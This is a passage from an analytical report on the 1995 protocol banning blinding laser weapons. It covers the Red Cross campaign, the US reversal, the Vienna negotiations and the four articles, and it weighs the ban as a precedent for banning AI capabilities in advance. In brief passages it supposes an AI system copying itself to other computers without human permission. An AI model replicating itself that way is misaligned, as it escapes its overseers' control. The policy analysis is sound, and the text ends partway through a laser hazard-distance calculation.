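# The 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning AI capabilities in advance

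## What it means to ban a weapon or capability in advance

A preventive ban is one that states agree on before the thing it prohibits is in wide use. Such bans are rare in the law of war, where governments have usually acted only after a weapon had done its damage. The best-known modern case is a treaty text banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, which states adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995. Mathews (2001) writes in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that several countries had apparently been developing such lasers, and some had begun production, but no army had deployed them in battle. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, called the ban the first since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had used on the battlefield. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban.

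Campaigners have since treated the laser ban as a model. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, argued for a similar ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would likewise prohibit a particular ability before systems that have it become common. One such ability is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers and keeps them running without human help or permission.

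The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty under which states banned blinding lasers, has not produced another such ban. Sweden and the ICRC submitted the first written proposals on lasers to a CCW expert group in August 1994, and states adopted the finished text about fourteen months later, as the CCW Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) records. States took up autonomous weapons in the same forum in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, because some states would not accept the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

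The fourteen-month figure for the laser talks leaves out years of earlier work. Sweden and Switzerland first raised the matter in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings on it between 1989 and 1991. Even counting from 1986, lasers went from first mention to finished text in nine years, while autonomous weapons have been under discussion for thirteen years without a negotiation.

### The treaty and its consensus rule

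The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) is a framework treaty. Its main text covers how states join, leave and amend the treaty. The prohibitions are all in annexed protocols, each on one kind of weapon.

Mathews traces this design to a disagreement over how many weapons to ban. In the 1970s, neutral European states such as Sweden and developing states such as Egypt and Mexico wanted to prohibit a long list of weapons, including napalm, fragmentation weapons, anti-personnel mines and some small-calibre bullets. The large military powers of NATO and the Warsaw Pact resisted. When it became clear that states would agree on only a few types of weapon, the negotiators settled for an "umbrella" treaty to which later conferences could add protocols. It began with three protocols and now has five, on fragments that X-rays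 cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Eight Western states and allies also proposed a committee of experts to monitor compliance, but this failed.

A state that joins the treaty must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the others. By July 2023, 126 states had joined and 109 of them had accepted the protocol on lasers, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The parties hold a review conference every five years. They adopted the laser protocol at the first, and the decision of November 2026 came at the seventh.

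Any party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can have a conference called to consider it. The consensus rule grew out of practice; the 1980 text does not contain the word "consensus". Mathews notes that in the negotiations of the 1970s, delegates decided weapons issues by consensus, although a two-thirds vote could have settled other questions. By 1995 the ICRC expected the review conference to require consensus for any new protocol. The mandate of the expert group on autonomous weapons, as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) restated it, requires the group to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus".

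Consensus here means that a text passes only if no state objects, so every party has a veto. A reluctant state can also influence the wording long before any final decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a majority giving up one phrase after another in a single night to keep two states from blocking the outcome. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the agreed wording supports this account.

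Still, the veto alone cannot explain why talks progressed on one subject and not another, since the laser protocol passed under the same rule. States had called the 1995 conference mainly to deal with anti-personnel mines, which armies already held and used in enormous numbers. They finished the laser protocol on schedule but deadlocked over mines. Mathews recounts that they needed two more sessions, the last ending in May 1996, to agree on tighter restrictions. By then forty states wanted a total ban on mines but could not get one.

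The main practical argument for banning a weapon early is that an army that does not yet depend on it loses little by renouncing it. The disadvantage is that there are no victims to point to. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, a few interested states opposed them, and Doswald-Beck recalls that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

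### The legal grounds for banning a weapon

States that want to ban a weapon usually appeal to one of two rules of the law of war. The CCW's full title refers to both, describing weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects".

The rule against unnecessary suffering, also called superfluous injury, protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that injure them more than a military purpose requires. One example is a shell that bursts into plastic splinters. The splinters disable a soldier just as metal ones would, but a surgeon cannot find them on an X-ray, which makes the wound harder to treat and gives the attacker no added military advantage. The CCW's first protocol bans such weapons.

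Few cases are so easy, because the rule requires comparing the injury with the military gain, and people disagree about what to compare with what. States opposed to any rule on battlefield lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Blindness is a lesser harm than death, but compared with a wound that heals and takes the soldier out of the same battle, it is a lifelong disability with no added military benefit. Doswald-Beck also reports that many officials had trouble accepting that any limit applied to the damage one may do to enemy soldiers during combat.

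The rule of distinction protects civilians by requiring those who fight to tell them apart from soldiers and to attack only military targets. Anti-personnel mines clearly violate this rule because they explode under whoever steps on them, whether a soldier on patrol or a farmer years later. Mathews cites estimates from the early 1990s that mines killed or severely injured up to 27,000 people a year, most of them civilians.

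Officials accepted the protection of civilians much more readily than limits on harm to soldiers. This made the laser ban harder to argue for, because a soldier can aim a laser at a chosen person as precisely as a rifle. Supporters of the ban therefore had to argue mostly that the lasers caused unnecessary suffering. The case against autonomous weapons relies more on distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed at fighters but not at civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons would struggle to tell the two apart.

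New weapons may fall outside every existing treaty. Under the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, civilians and soldiers in such cases remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW's preamble repeats the clause. In June 1995, when no treaty mentioned blinding lasers, the European Parliament used the clause's language to declare deliberate blinding contrary to humanity and public conscience.

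Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has. On one reading, humanity and public conscience are independent standards, and a weapon that violates them is unlawful even if it breaks no other rule. On the other, they only guide the interpretation of existing rules. Human Rights Watch holds that the clause matters on either reading, and that the laser talks prove it can justify a preventive ban. The talks show only that the clause gave governments language for their objections. It did not settle the law, and the ban's strongest supporters knew this. Sweden believed that blinding lasers were already illegal but still wanted a protocol. Its reason, given in a 1994 working paper, was that a general principle is not enough when someone needs a definite answer about a new weapon.

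Both rules concern injuries in war, which limits how far these grounds apply to AI. An AI system that copies itself to another computer injures nobody by doing so and may never be used in war, so a ban on that ability would need a different justification.

### Which acts a ban covers

A ban on a weapon can apply to several different acts, and states often accept a prohibition on some while refusing it for others.

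The narrowest common form of ban covers only a weapon's use. GICHD's booklet *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons, but their development, production, stockpiling and transfer were not banned until the conventions of 1972 and 1993. A ban on transfer stops states from supplying others. The laser protocol, for example, bars its parties from supplying blinding lasers to any state or armed group. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans production and also possession, so its parties must destroy the mines they have. A ban on development, such as the one in the 1972 convention on biological weapons, applies earliest, while a weapon is still in the laboratory.

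A ban is harder for outsiders to verify when it covers earlier stages, such as development. Battlefield use leaves wounded people and witnesses, while development may leave nothing visible beyond a building where scientists work. This difficulty shaped the laser protocol, which covers only use and transfer. Ten states wanted it to cover production as well, but four objected that this would require verification measures, which there was no time to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, found no provision in the protocol for verification and nothing to prevent development or stockpiling. A party could therefore build and store blinding lasers without violating it.

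Leaving possession and development legal may be tolerable for lasers, because a stored laser cannot blind anyone until a person uses it. This reasoning is weaker for an AI system that might copy itself without anyone deciding that it should. A ban on use alone depends on a human user who can obey it. If the worry is that the system will act without one, the ban has to apply earlier, to possession or development, where compliance is hardest to check.

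### How a ban describes its object

Negotiators also have to specify what the prohibited acts apply to, which they can do in several ways. The first four examples in the table come from UNODA's summaries of the CCW's protocols. The last comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons.

| Description by | Example | What an outsider needs in order to apply it |
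|---|---|---|
| Physical property | Anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find | A sample of the mine and a detector |
| Design purpose | Lasers designed to cause permanent blindness | Evidence of what the designers intended |
| Effect | Weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays | Medical records, or a test of the weapon |
| Conduct | Attacking civilians with incendiary weapons | Knowledge of who aimed at whom |
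| Measured capability | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention | Access to the system and an agreed test |

Whether a ban is defined by a weapon's design purpose or by its effect can change which weapons are legal. UNODA's page describes the rule on undetectable fragments in both ways, as covering weapons "designed to injure" with such fragments and as covering weapons whose "primary effect" is to do so. Suppose a manufacturer gives a grenade a plastic casing because plastic is cheap, and splinters from the casing cause most of the wounds. A ban by effect covers the grenade, but a ban by design purpose arguably does not, since nobody chose the plastic to hide fragments from X-rays.

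Lasers raised the same issue. The ICRC's 1994 draft began with a ban on conduct, prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare whatever the weapon. Under that wording, a soldier who deliberately blinded an enemy with a range-finder, a laser made for measuring distance, would have committed the prohibited act. States eventually based the ban on design purpose instead, and the central article of the final protocol applies only to laser weapons specifically designed to blind.

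Defining a ban by capability is also difficult, because abilities come in degrees and a system can have one that its makers neither intended nor noticed. AI developers look for such abilities with capability evaluations, sets of tasks that measure whether a model can do a particular thing. The parties to a treaty that relied on these evaluations would need to agree on the tasks, who runs them and what score counts as having the ability. They would also need a way to keep the tests current, because a model that fails today may pass once someone gives it better tools.

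### Three questions for any preventive ban

A ban has to name both the acts it prohibits and the object it covers. A banned thing is specifiable if different parties, working from the same description, would sort the same cases into banned and permitted. "Inhumane weapons" fails this test because governments can agree on the phrase and still disagree about whether any given weapon is inhumane. "Mines that a standard detector cannot find" comes close to passing.

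Even if a ban clearly describes what it prohibits, outsiders without access to the evidence may be unable to tell whether a state has broken it. Their access depends partly on whether the evidence appears on a battlefield, in a shipment, in a factory or only inside a laboratory. A ban on developing a certain AI model could be precisely worded, but other governments might have no way to learn what a company had trained on its own computers.

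Bans differ in how much they require states to give up. When the United States accepted a ban on blinding lasers in September 1995, it insisted that lasers for targeting, range-finding and communications were vital to its forces, and the protocol did not prohibit them. A total ban on mines required armies to give up a weapon they already relied on. For an AI capability, the sacrifice depends on how easily the unwanted ability can be separated from the wanted ones. A model that can rent servers, install software and keep programs running is valuable to any business with computers to manage, and it already has much of what it would need to copy itself.

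## How blinding lasers came to be banned

The campaign that led to the laser protocol began with the Swedish and Swiss proposal of 1986, but governments had already discussed such weapons for more than a decade. Sweden first proposed banning them in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). The ban came twenty-two years later, and for most of that time the idea had very little support.

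### Early proposals

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target. In 1974 and 1976 the ICRC brought government experts together in Lucerne and Lugano to discuss conventional weapons, including lasers aimed at people, which were one of several "future weapons" considered. Peters (1996) writes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that the experts had little information and that some thought such a weapon unlikely in the near future. But the US military awarded its first contracts for laser weapons in 1975 and 1976.

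A few states raised lasers again at the conference that drew up the CCW between 1978 and 1980, but did not pursue the subject. The 1986 proposal achieved little more, leading only to a resolution that asked governments to take care that new weapons complied with the law. Doswald-Beck reports that Sweden raised the issue at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

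By April 1988 Sweden had narrowed its request to a ban on using lasers as weapons against people. It now accepted that armies could lawfully dazzle soldiers briefly, use lasers for range-finding and aiming, and blind people incidentally while doing so. Delegates in Geneva, and in New York two months later, still declined to take up the proposal. All three concessions reappear in the 1995 protocol, so Sweden had offered much of the final agreement seven years earlier. Narrowing the request was evidently not enough while most governments doubted that the weapon was real.

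The record of the 1988 proposal comes from an opponent, the US Army's Judge Advocate General, who is its senior lawyer. He described it in a legal opinion that September, available as ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), and concluded that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was lawful. One of his arguments was that nobody would have sought a new rule if the old law had already forbidden the practice. He also argued that if a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, he saw no reason why it should be unlawful to aim one at a soldier walking ten metres away. But the law of war does draw such distinctions. Doswald-Beck points out that it prohibits direct attacks on civilians but accepts that an attack on a military target may harm some.

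### The Red Cross meetings

After 1986 the ICRC searched military journals for signs that armies were developing lasers meant to blind, and found several. In June 1989 it held the first of its four expert meetings, for weapons engineers, officers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. They considered whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons, whether the beams would blind people, whether existing law already prohibited them and whether a treaty was possible. They mainly concluded that these questions needed more work.

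Laser and eye specialists examined the physics and medical effects of blinding lasers in May and June 1990. Light with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres passes through the front of the eye, which focuses it on the retina and makes it some 100,000 times more intense. A beam too weak to harm skin can therefore burn the retina or make it bleed, and no treatment repairs the damage. Goggles protect only against the wavelengths their makers expected. The specialists also doubted that anyone could build a laser that would only dazzle, because a beam that dazzles at long range can blind someone closer. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites a 1990 medical projection that lasers would damage the sight of a quarter to a half of the soldiers who fought without eye protection.

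In November 1990 surgeons, psychiatrists and other doctors compared blindness with the usual injuries of war, because opponents of a ban argued that blindness was no worse. Studies of particular wars had found that about 60 per cent of the wounded recovered completely and 10 per cent remained permanently disabled. A soldier with a laser burn in the centre of the retina would almost never recover.

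In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding with lasers was already illegal, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and recommended a new protocol to the CCW. Human Rights Watch notes that nobody at any of the meetings argued that the weapons were militarily essential, although participants could think of uses for them.

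Later that year the ICRC drafted a resolution condemning blinding as a method of warfare, for a Red Cross conference planned for Budapest. The conference did not meet until 1995, so governments never voted on the draft. Early consultations had shown that a few governments opposed it and many others did not consider the matter urgent.

### The weapons in the early 1990s

By then several of the weapons existed as prototypes. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American programmes, most of them unknown to the public. The earliest projects, for helicopters and tanks, had ended in the 1980s, and the Army had turned to weapons for ground troops. Martin Marietta built Stingray, a laser mounted on an armoured vehicle. Three companies competed to supply a laser that one soldier could carry, and Lockheed Sanders won with the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a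 42-pound device mounted on an M-16 rifle. One of the losing designs, Allied-Signal's Dazer, went to US special operations forces.

The Army described these lasers as weapons against equipment. A soldier with an LCMS would look for enemy sights and cameras and fire the beam at them. The beam would temporarily overload a night-vision camera's sensor without hurting the person watching its screen. But binoculars and simple gun sights have no sensor, and they concentrate the beam into the eye of whoever is looking through them. The LCMS could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), but a 1994 Army legal review called its effect on people "ancillary".

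The Army sent two Stingrays to the 1991 Gulf War, and Dazer went too, but troops used neither. In January 1995 three experimental lasers went to Somalia, where US Marines were covering the withdrawal of UN troops. Arkin reports that the commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, prohibited using them to dazzle people. Marines did use one, the Saber 203, to shine a spot of light on the chests of people in a threatening crowd, who mistook it for a gun's aiming laser and ran. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without fully fielding one.

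In March 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered the ZM-87, a 33-kilogram laser on a tripod, at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi. Its leaflet listed among the laser's main uses "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Norinco said the laser could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and at up to five if the victim was looking through a sight with sevenfold magnification.

These weapons were physically similar to lasers that armies used every day. The rangefinder on the American M1 tank worked at 1,064 nanometres and Dazer at 755, both within the band that damages the retina. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the weapons and keep the rangefinders, but conceded that it did not seem possible to separate them by technical characteristics. It distinguished them by function instead. A rangefinder helps another weapon hit its target, while a laser weapon does the damage with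 its own beam. An inspector who measured only the beam often could not have told which kind of device had produced it.

### Reports of earlier use

A blinding laser may have been used in war before states banned such weapons. During the Falklands War of 1982, a British ship reportedly used a laser to dazzle attacking pilots. The British government later said that the device was meant to cause only temporary effects and no longer existed. Doswald-Beck regards it as the only blinding laser that any armed force had deployed.

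In August 1990 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center judged it "highly probable" that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. It thought Iraq might have aimed tank rangefinders and other lasers at Iranian troops to blind them. A CIA document dated June 1997 puts Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers at more than 4,000, but the document's origin is hard to establish.

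At least two Americans suffered laser injuries in the Gulf War. One was measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker when he saw a red flash and lost the sight in his left eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the ICRC considered him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. His doctors found damage consistent with a laser burn, but an ordinary rangefinder could also have caused it. The other soldier was injured during an exercise among friendly forces.

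In 1987 the Pentagon complained that Soviet ships were also shining lasers at Western aircraft in peacetime. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement not to use lasers in ways that could harm each other's forces in peacetime. Four more incidents occurred that autumn, before the agreement took effect.

These reports make it likely that soldiers had already used lasers against eyesight, mostly with equipment designed for other purposes, but they do not establish that any army had fielded a laser built to cause permanent blindness. Peters calls the protocol a ban before "widescale deployment", which is safer than saying that nobody had used the weapon in battle.

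### The first drafts

In February 1993, France requested a conference to review the CCW. The agenda was devoted to landmines, and it left room for a new protocol only because of persistent pressure from Sweden. The preparatory group of experts first set aside a session for new subjects in August 1994.

Sweden and the ICRC each brought a draft text on lasers to that session. Sweden's prohibited using laser beams against people "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC wanted to avoid disputes about what a soldier had intended or could have foreseen, so its draft prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, and also prohibited using laser weapons against eyesight. Twelve of the thirteen states that spoke approved of a ban on blinding people with lasers, but many wanted wording that would still allow lasers to be used for range-finding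 and marking targets.

The broad version was dropped at the next meeting, in January 1995. Several governments said they could accept a ban on blinding with lasers but were uncomfortable with one that covered blinding weapons of any type. The chairman then circulated a draft with three articles. The first prohibited using laser beams against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. The second prohibited laser weapons "primarily designed to blind", and the third exempted blinding that occurred as a side effect of legitimate laser use. France and Britain worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could still be accused of violating the first article. France also wanted to keep using lasers to detect enemy optical instruments.

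By the end of that meeting, 25 states had spoken in favor of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

Since a single objection could stop the protocol, the ICRC tried to win over governments at home. In September 1994 it had published a short brochure with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover. It recruited medical associations, organisations of blind people and veterans' groups. Supporters also had lasers added to resolutions about landmines, a much better-known problem, and the European Parliament passed one such resolution in June 1995 by 247 votes to 3.

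In May 1995 the ICRC went further and declared that blinding as a method of warfare was already illegal. According to *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan, 1996), the ICRC had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation of international law. Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer who had been a delegate to the original CCW negotiations, thought the ICRC was wrong about the law. He also warned that the ICRC, which often monitors the trials of prisoners of war, would now apparently accept blinding as a valid charge against a soldier whose own government considered it lawful.

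### The American reversal

In February 1995 President Clinton told three members of Congress who supported a ban on blinding lasers that negotiating about lasers could divert attention from landmines. Peters, who worked for Human Rights Watch and attended the conference, found this unconvincing because the same three were leading supporters of a landmine ban. In March an assistant secretary of defense told two of them in a letter that the department had only two laser systems. Human Rights Watch published its list of ten in May and warned that the Army hoped to begin producing the LCMS in June.

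That report, the press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC led the Pentagon to begin a high-level review. Norinco's sales leaflet had appeared at about the same time, and Doswald-Beck credits the Chinese and American weapons with convincing many ministries that the problem was no longer distant. The spread of such lasers also threatened American troops. A Marine Corps document warned that Marines who looked towards the enemy through binoculars or laser rangefinders "now risk permanent blindness".

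On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, urging him to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. (Human Rights Watch gives the number as 48.) Perry found that few senior officers considered blinding a useful or appropriate method of warfare. His deputy under-secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements".

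The lack of interest had practical causes. A soldier firing a laser could not easily see whether he had hit anyone, smoke and dust weakened the beam, and guided weapons could already destroy many of the same targets from farther away. As late as July 1995 the Army had not worked out tactics for the LCMS. In *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goldblat also judged that blinding lasers had limited military value.

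Perry announced the new policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference. The Pentagon would prohibit the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and support negotiations toward the same prohibition. Unenhanced vision means sight with the naked eye or with glasses or contact lenses.

The day before, the Army had awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS weapons and twenty-five low-power training versions, the first part of a $275 million programme to buy about 2,500 of the weapons at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Arkin, who also advised Human Rights Watch on lasers, gives lower figures of $12 million for twenty weapons and $250 million for the programme. The timing of the contract supports Human Rights Watch's suspicion that the Pentagon had chosen its words to protect the LCMS. A weapon described as attacking optical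 equipment was arguably not designed to blind unenhanced vision.

Nevertheless, on 5 October the Deputy Secretary of Defense, John White, ordered the Army to end the LCMS programme. When the Pentagon announced this a week later, its spokesman said that Perry wanted to take the lead "by swearing off the development and use" of lasers intended to blind people. The United States gave up a weapon that its own wording might have allowed it to keep. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* quotes a different explanation, that the public stigma of laser weapons had ended the programme. Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) describes a later effort to rework the LCMS as a dazzler, a laser meant to overwhelm sight only briefly.

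Pressure from campaigners and Congress best explains why the Pentagon reconsidered its policy in 1995. It probably succeeded so quickly because almost nobody in the senior ranks wanted to defend keeping the weapon. A similar campaign against a laser that commanders relied on, such as a rangefinder, would have met much stronger resistance.

### The negotiation in Vienna

The conference opened on 25 September. Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany chaired the committee on lasers and set aside only four half-day sessions for the subject. Nobody knew whether China would agree to a protocol until the first session, when its delegate said he was ready to negotiate.

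The drafts became narrower over fourteen months. For example, they differed in whether they would have covered a soldier who deliberately blinded an enemy with an ordinary rangefinder.

| Text | What it prohibited | Deliberate blinding with a rangefinder |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, August 1994 | Using laser beams against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging eyesight | Covered |
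| ICRC, August 1994 | Blinding as a method of warfare; using laser weapons against eyesight | Covered |
| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Using laser beams against eyesight as a method of warfare; using lasers primarily designed to blind | Covered, if it counted as a method of warfare |
| US policy, September 1995 | Using lasers specifically designed to blind unenhanced vision permanently | Not covered |
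| Final text, October 1995 | Using or transferring laser weapons designed, at least in part, to blind unenhanced vision permanently | Outside the ban, but states must take precautions against blinding |

The United States submitted its policy wording as the definition of the banned weapon. It had added "unenhanced vision" to allow lasers that attack optical systems. Delegates understood the phrase "specifically designed" differently. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose from the ban. Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans said that their phrase included a laser for which blinding was one of several functions, and the ICRC urged them to write this into the text. The delegates agreed after consulting their capitals, which made the American wording stricter on this point. The article now covers weapons designed to blind "as their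 sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

The chairman's general rule against turning any laser on people's eyes caused the most disagreement. Britain and the United States feared that their soldiers would face war crimes charges for blinding people by accident. Britain said it would have to restrict the normal use of lasers to avoid all risk of blinding, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany answered that the potential victims mattered more than the potential defendants. On 29 September it offered a compromise that would have prohibited orders to use lasers to blind people. China considered this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative. The United States also rejected the phrase "method of warfare", which had already caused it difficulty under the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons.

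On 3 October a small group led by a Bulgarian delegate, Mr Poptchev, proposed a different draft, which required states to instruct their forces to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function" and to keep cases of blindness to a minimum. Sweden thought this too vague and asked for more informal talks that evening. Those talks produced the present article, under which states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently. The duty falls on governments, as Britain and the United States had wanted, and no longer on the individual soldier. Doswald-Beck could not say how the negotiators reached this wording, though she thought the phrase about precautions came from the Dutch.

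The same evening, the negotiators added the phrase "laser systems used against optical equipment" to the exemption for accidental blinding, apparently to persuade certain delegations to accept the article on precautions. Arkin attributes the exemption to American insistence and calls the added phrase a loophole.

Delegates also argued about how much sight a person must lose to count as blind. The United States wanted an exact figure so that states could tell whether they were complying. Austria had suggested a threshold from the World Health Organization, at which a person sees at 20 feet what others see at 200. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, objected that this scale measures the kind of blurring that cataracts cause, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended describing what a victim could no longer do. A few delegations insisted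 on a number, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The final definition contains both a description and Austria's figure.

A ban on production had been in square brackets, which marked unsettled points, since the January draft. It failed because of the objection about verification, and Hoffmann himself believed it would require intrusive inspections. Its supporters could only record in the committee's report that they wanted to return to the subject at a later conference.

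Austria had more success with a ban on transfer. It argued that without one, a state that accepted the protocol could pass the weapons to a state that had not, which could then use them. Several delegations complained that the talks on use were already hard enough, but most supported Austria, and the doubters agreed to ask their governments for new instructions. The provision was still uncertain on 3 October but was in the text two days later. Doswald-Beck's account mentions no demand for inspections to enforce the transfer ban, whereas such a demand had been the main obstacle to the production ban. Austria also proposed, with strong support from India, that parties consult each other about compliance, but the committee ran out of time.

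The committee finished negotiating on 5 October, the day White ended the LCMS programme, and approved the text by consensus at a formal meeting on 6 October. At that meeting, several states said they understood the protocol to prohibit deliberate blinding in general, and the United States objected to that reading. Fifteen states had expressed regret that the rules were not stricter. The full conference adopted the protocol by consensus on 13 October. By Carnahan's count, 44 states took part.

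## What the laser protocol forbids, and how it has held

The protocol adopted in Vienna has four short articles. Article 1 contains the ban, Article 2 requires armies to take precautions with all their lasers, Article 3 exempts accidental blinding, and Article 4 defines permanent blindness.

### The four articles

Article 1 prohibits states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind unenhanced vision, or transferring them to any state or armed group. Legality depends on what the makers designed a weapon to do, so a rangefinder that happens to blind someone is legal, and using a weapon designed to blind is illegal even if it never hits anyone. Proof of that purpose has to come from specifications, test reports, manuals or advertising. Norinco's leaflet for the ZM-87 is unusually clear evidence because it listed injuring eyes among the weapon's main uses. By contrast,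 Doswald-Beck noticed that defence press articles from 1992 onwards tended to mention only dazzling and leave out the permanent damage.

The article covers weapons for which blinding is only one of several combat functions, so a maker cannot escape the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second use. But a maker can still deny that blinding is a function at all. Converted equipment is another difficulty. Peters cites a Pentagon plan for 1996 that named Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. A workshop that rebuilds a rangefinder to blind people has presumably designed a weapon, even though the original manufacturer did not, but a soldier who points an unmodified rangefinder at someone's face has not designed one.

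Article 2 requires governments, rather than individual soldiers, to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with any military laser, including by training their forces. The CCW's older protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian needs. Under that definition, a commander who needs to mark a target with a laser may do so even if someone might look into the beam. Doswald-Beck thinks the article still rules out any order to blind soldiers with a rangefinder. Some delegates in Vienna also said informally that the precautions could include buying eye-safe rangefinders.

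Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. The exemption makes sense for a laser that attacks a camera, because the beam can injure only someone who happens to be in its path. Binoculars, however, let the beam straight into the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness is deliberate and direct, so Article 3 cannot cover it, and Peters agrees. Vice, in an article on military lasers, read the protocol as apparently accepting such blinding. The European Parliament complained in November 1995 that the text had "loopholes" for lasers that target optical systems.

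Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a loss of sight that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart. The United States had proposed 20/400, the World Health Organization's figure for blindness in the strict sense. Fewer injuries would have counted as blindness under that threshold.

Professor Marshall objected in Vienna that this scale measures blur, which makes it a poor measure of laser injuries. If a laser burns the centre of the retina, the victim loses all visual acuity and the figure adds no information. If it burns the surrounding area, the victim may lose much of the field of vision and still read the letters straight ahead, so the figure doesn't reflect the injury. Sir John Wilson, who represented the UN Development Programme, agreed with Marshall. Delegates knew about the problem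 but kept the scale because no other measurement had international recognition. The conference's final declaration left open the possibility of returning to the subject.

Acuity must also fall below 20/200 "using both eyes", so someone who loses one eye completely but can still read the chart with the other is not permanently blind under Article 4. Because Article 1 relies on this definition, an army could in principle design a laser to reduce its victims' sight to 20/100 for life without violating the ban.

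None of the protocol's four articles mentions the kinds of conflict it covers. The CCW originally covered mainly wars between states. Austria wanted the laser protocol to apply in peacetime too, and seven states favoured wording that would cover "all circumstances". The delegates agreed to include civil wars and planned to take the wording from the revised protocol on mines, but the mine talks broke down, so they had no wording to copy. A 2001 amendment to the CCW extended it to civil wars for states that accept the amendment. Ninety had done so by March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The United States promised in May 1996 not to use the banned lasers "at all times", but the protocol does not clearly require this of any state.

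### Why the ban sets no limit on power

A limit on beam strength would have been easier to check than a designer's purpose, but nobody in Vienna suggested one. The ICRC thought a technical description would be extremely difficult to write and would delay the protocol.

A laser beam widens as it travels, so its light spreads over a larger area and becomes less dangerous. Safety engineers calculate a "nominal ocular hazard distance", beyond which the light falls below the exposure limit for the eye. A European Union guide to light hazards at work, available from the University of Glasgow, gives this formula for a round beam:

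hazard distance = (√(4P / πE) − a) / φ

Here P is the laser's power in watts, E is the exposure limit in watts per square metre, a is the beam's width in metres as it leaves the device, and φ is the angle at which the beam spreads, in radians. The square root is the width at which the beam is weak enough to meet the limit. The rest of the formula gives the distance at which the beam reaches that width.

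For example, a 0.2-watt visible laser might have a beam that starts 1 millimetre wide and spreads at 1 milliradian, or 1 millimetre for every metre travelled. For accidental exposure to visible light, the University of Dundee uses a limit of 25.4 watts per square metre, assuming that the person blinks or turns away after a quarter of a second. The beam falls to that limit when it is 10 centimetres wide, 99 metres from the laser.

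| Distance from the laser | Width of the beam | Intensity | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 11 mm | about 2,100 W/m² | 83 times as high |
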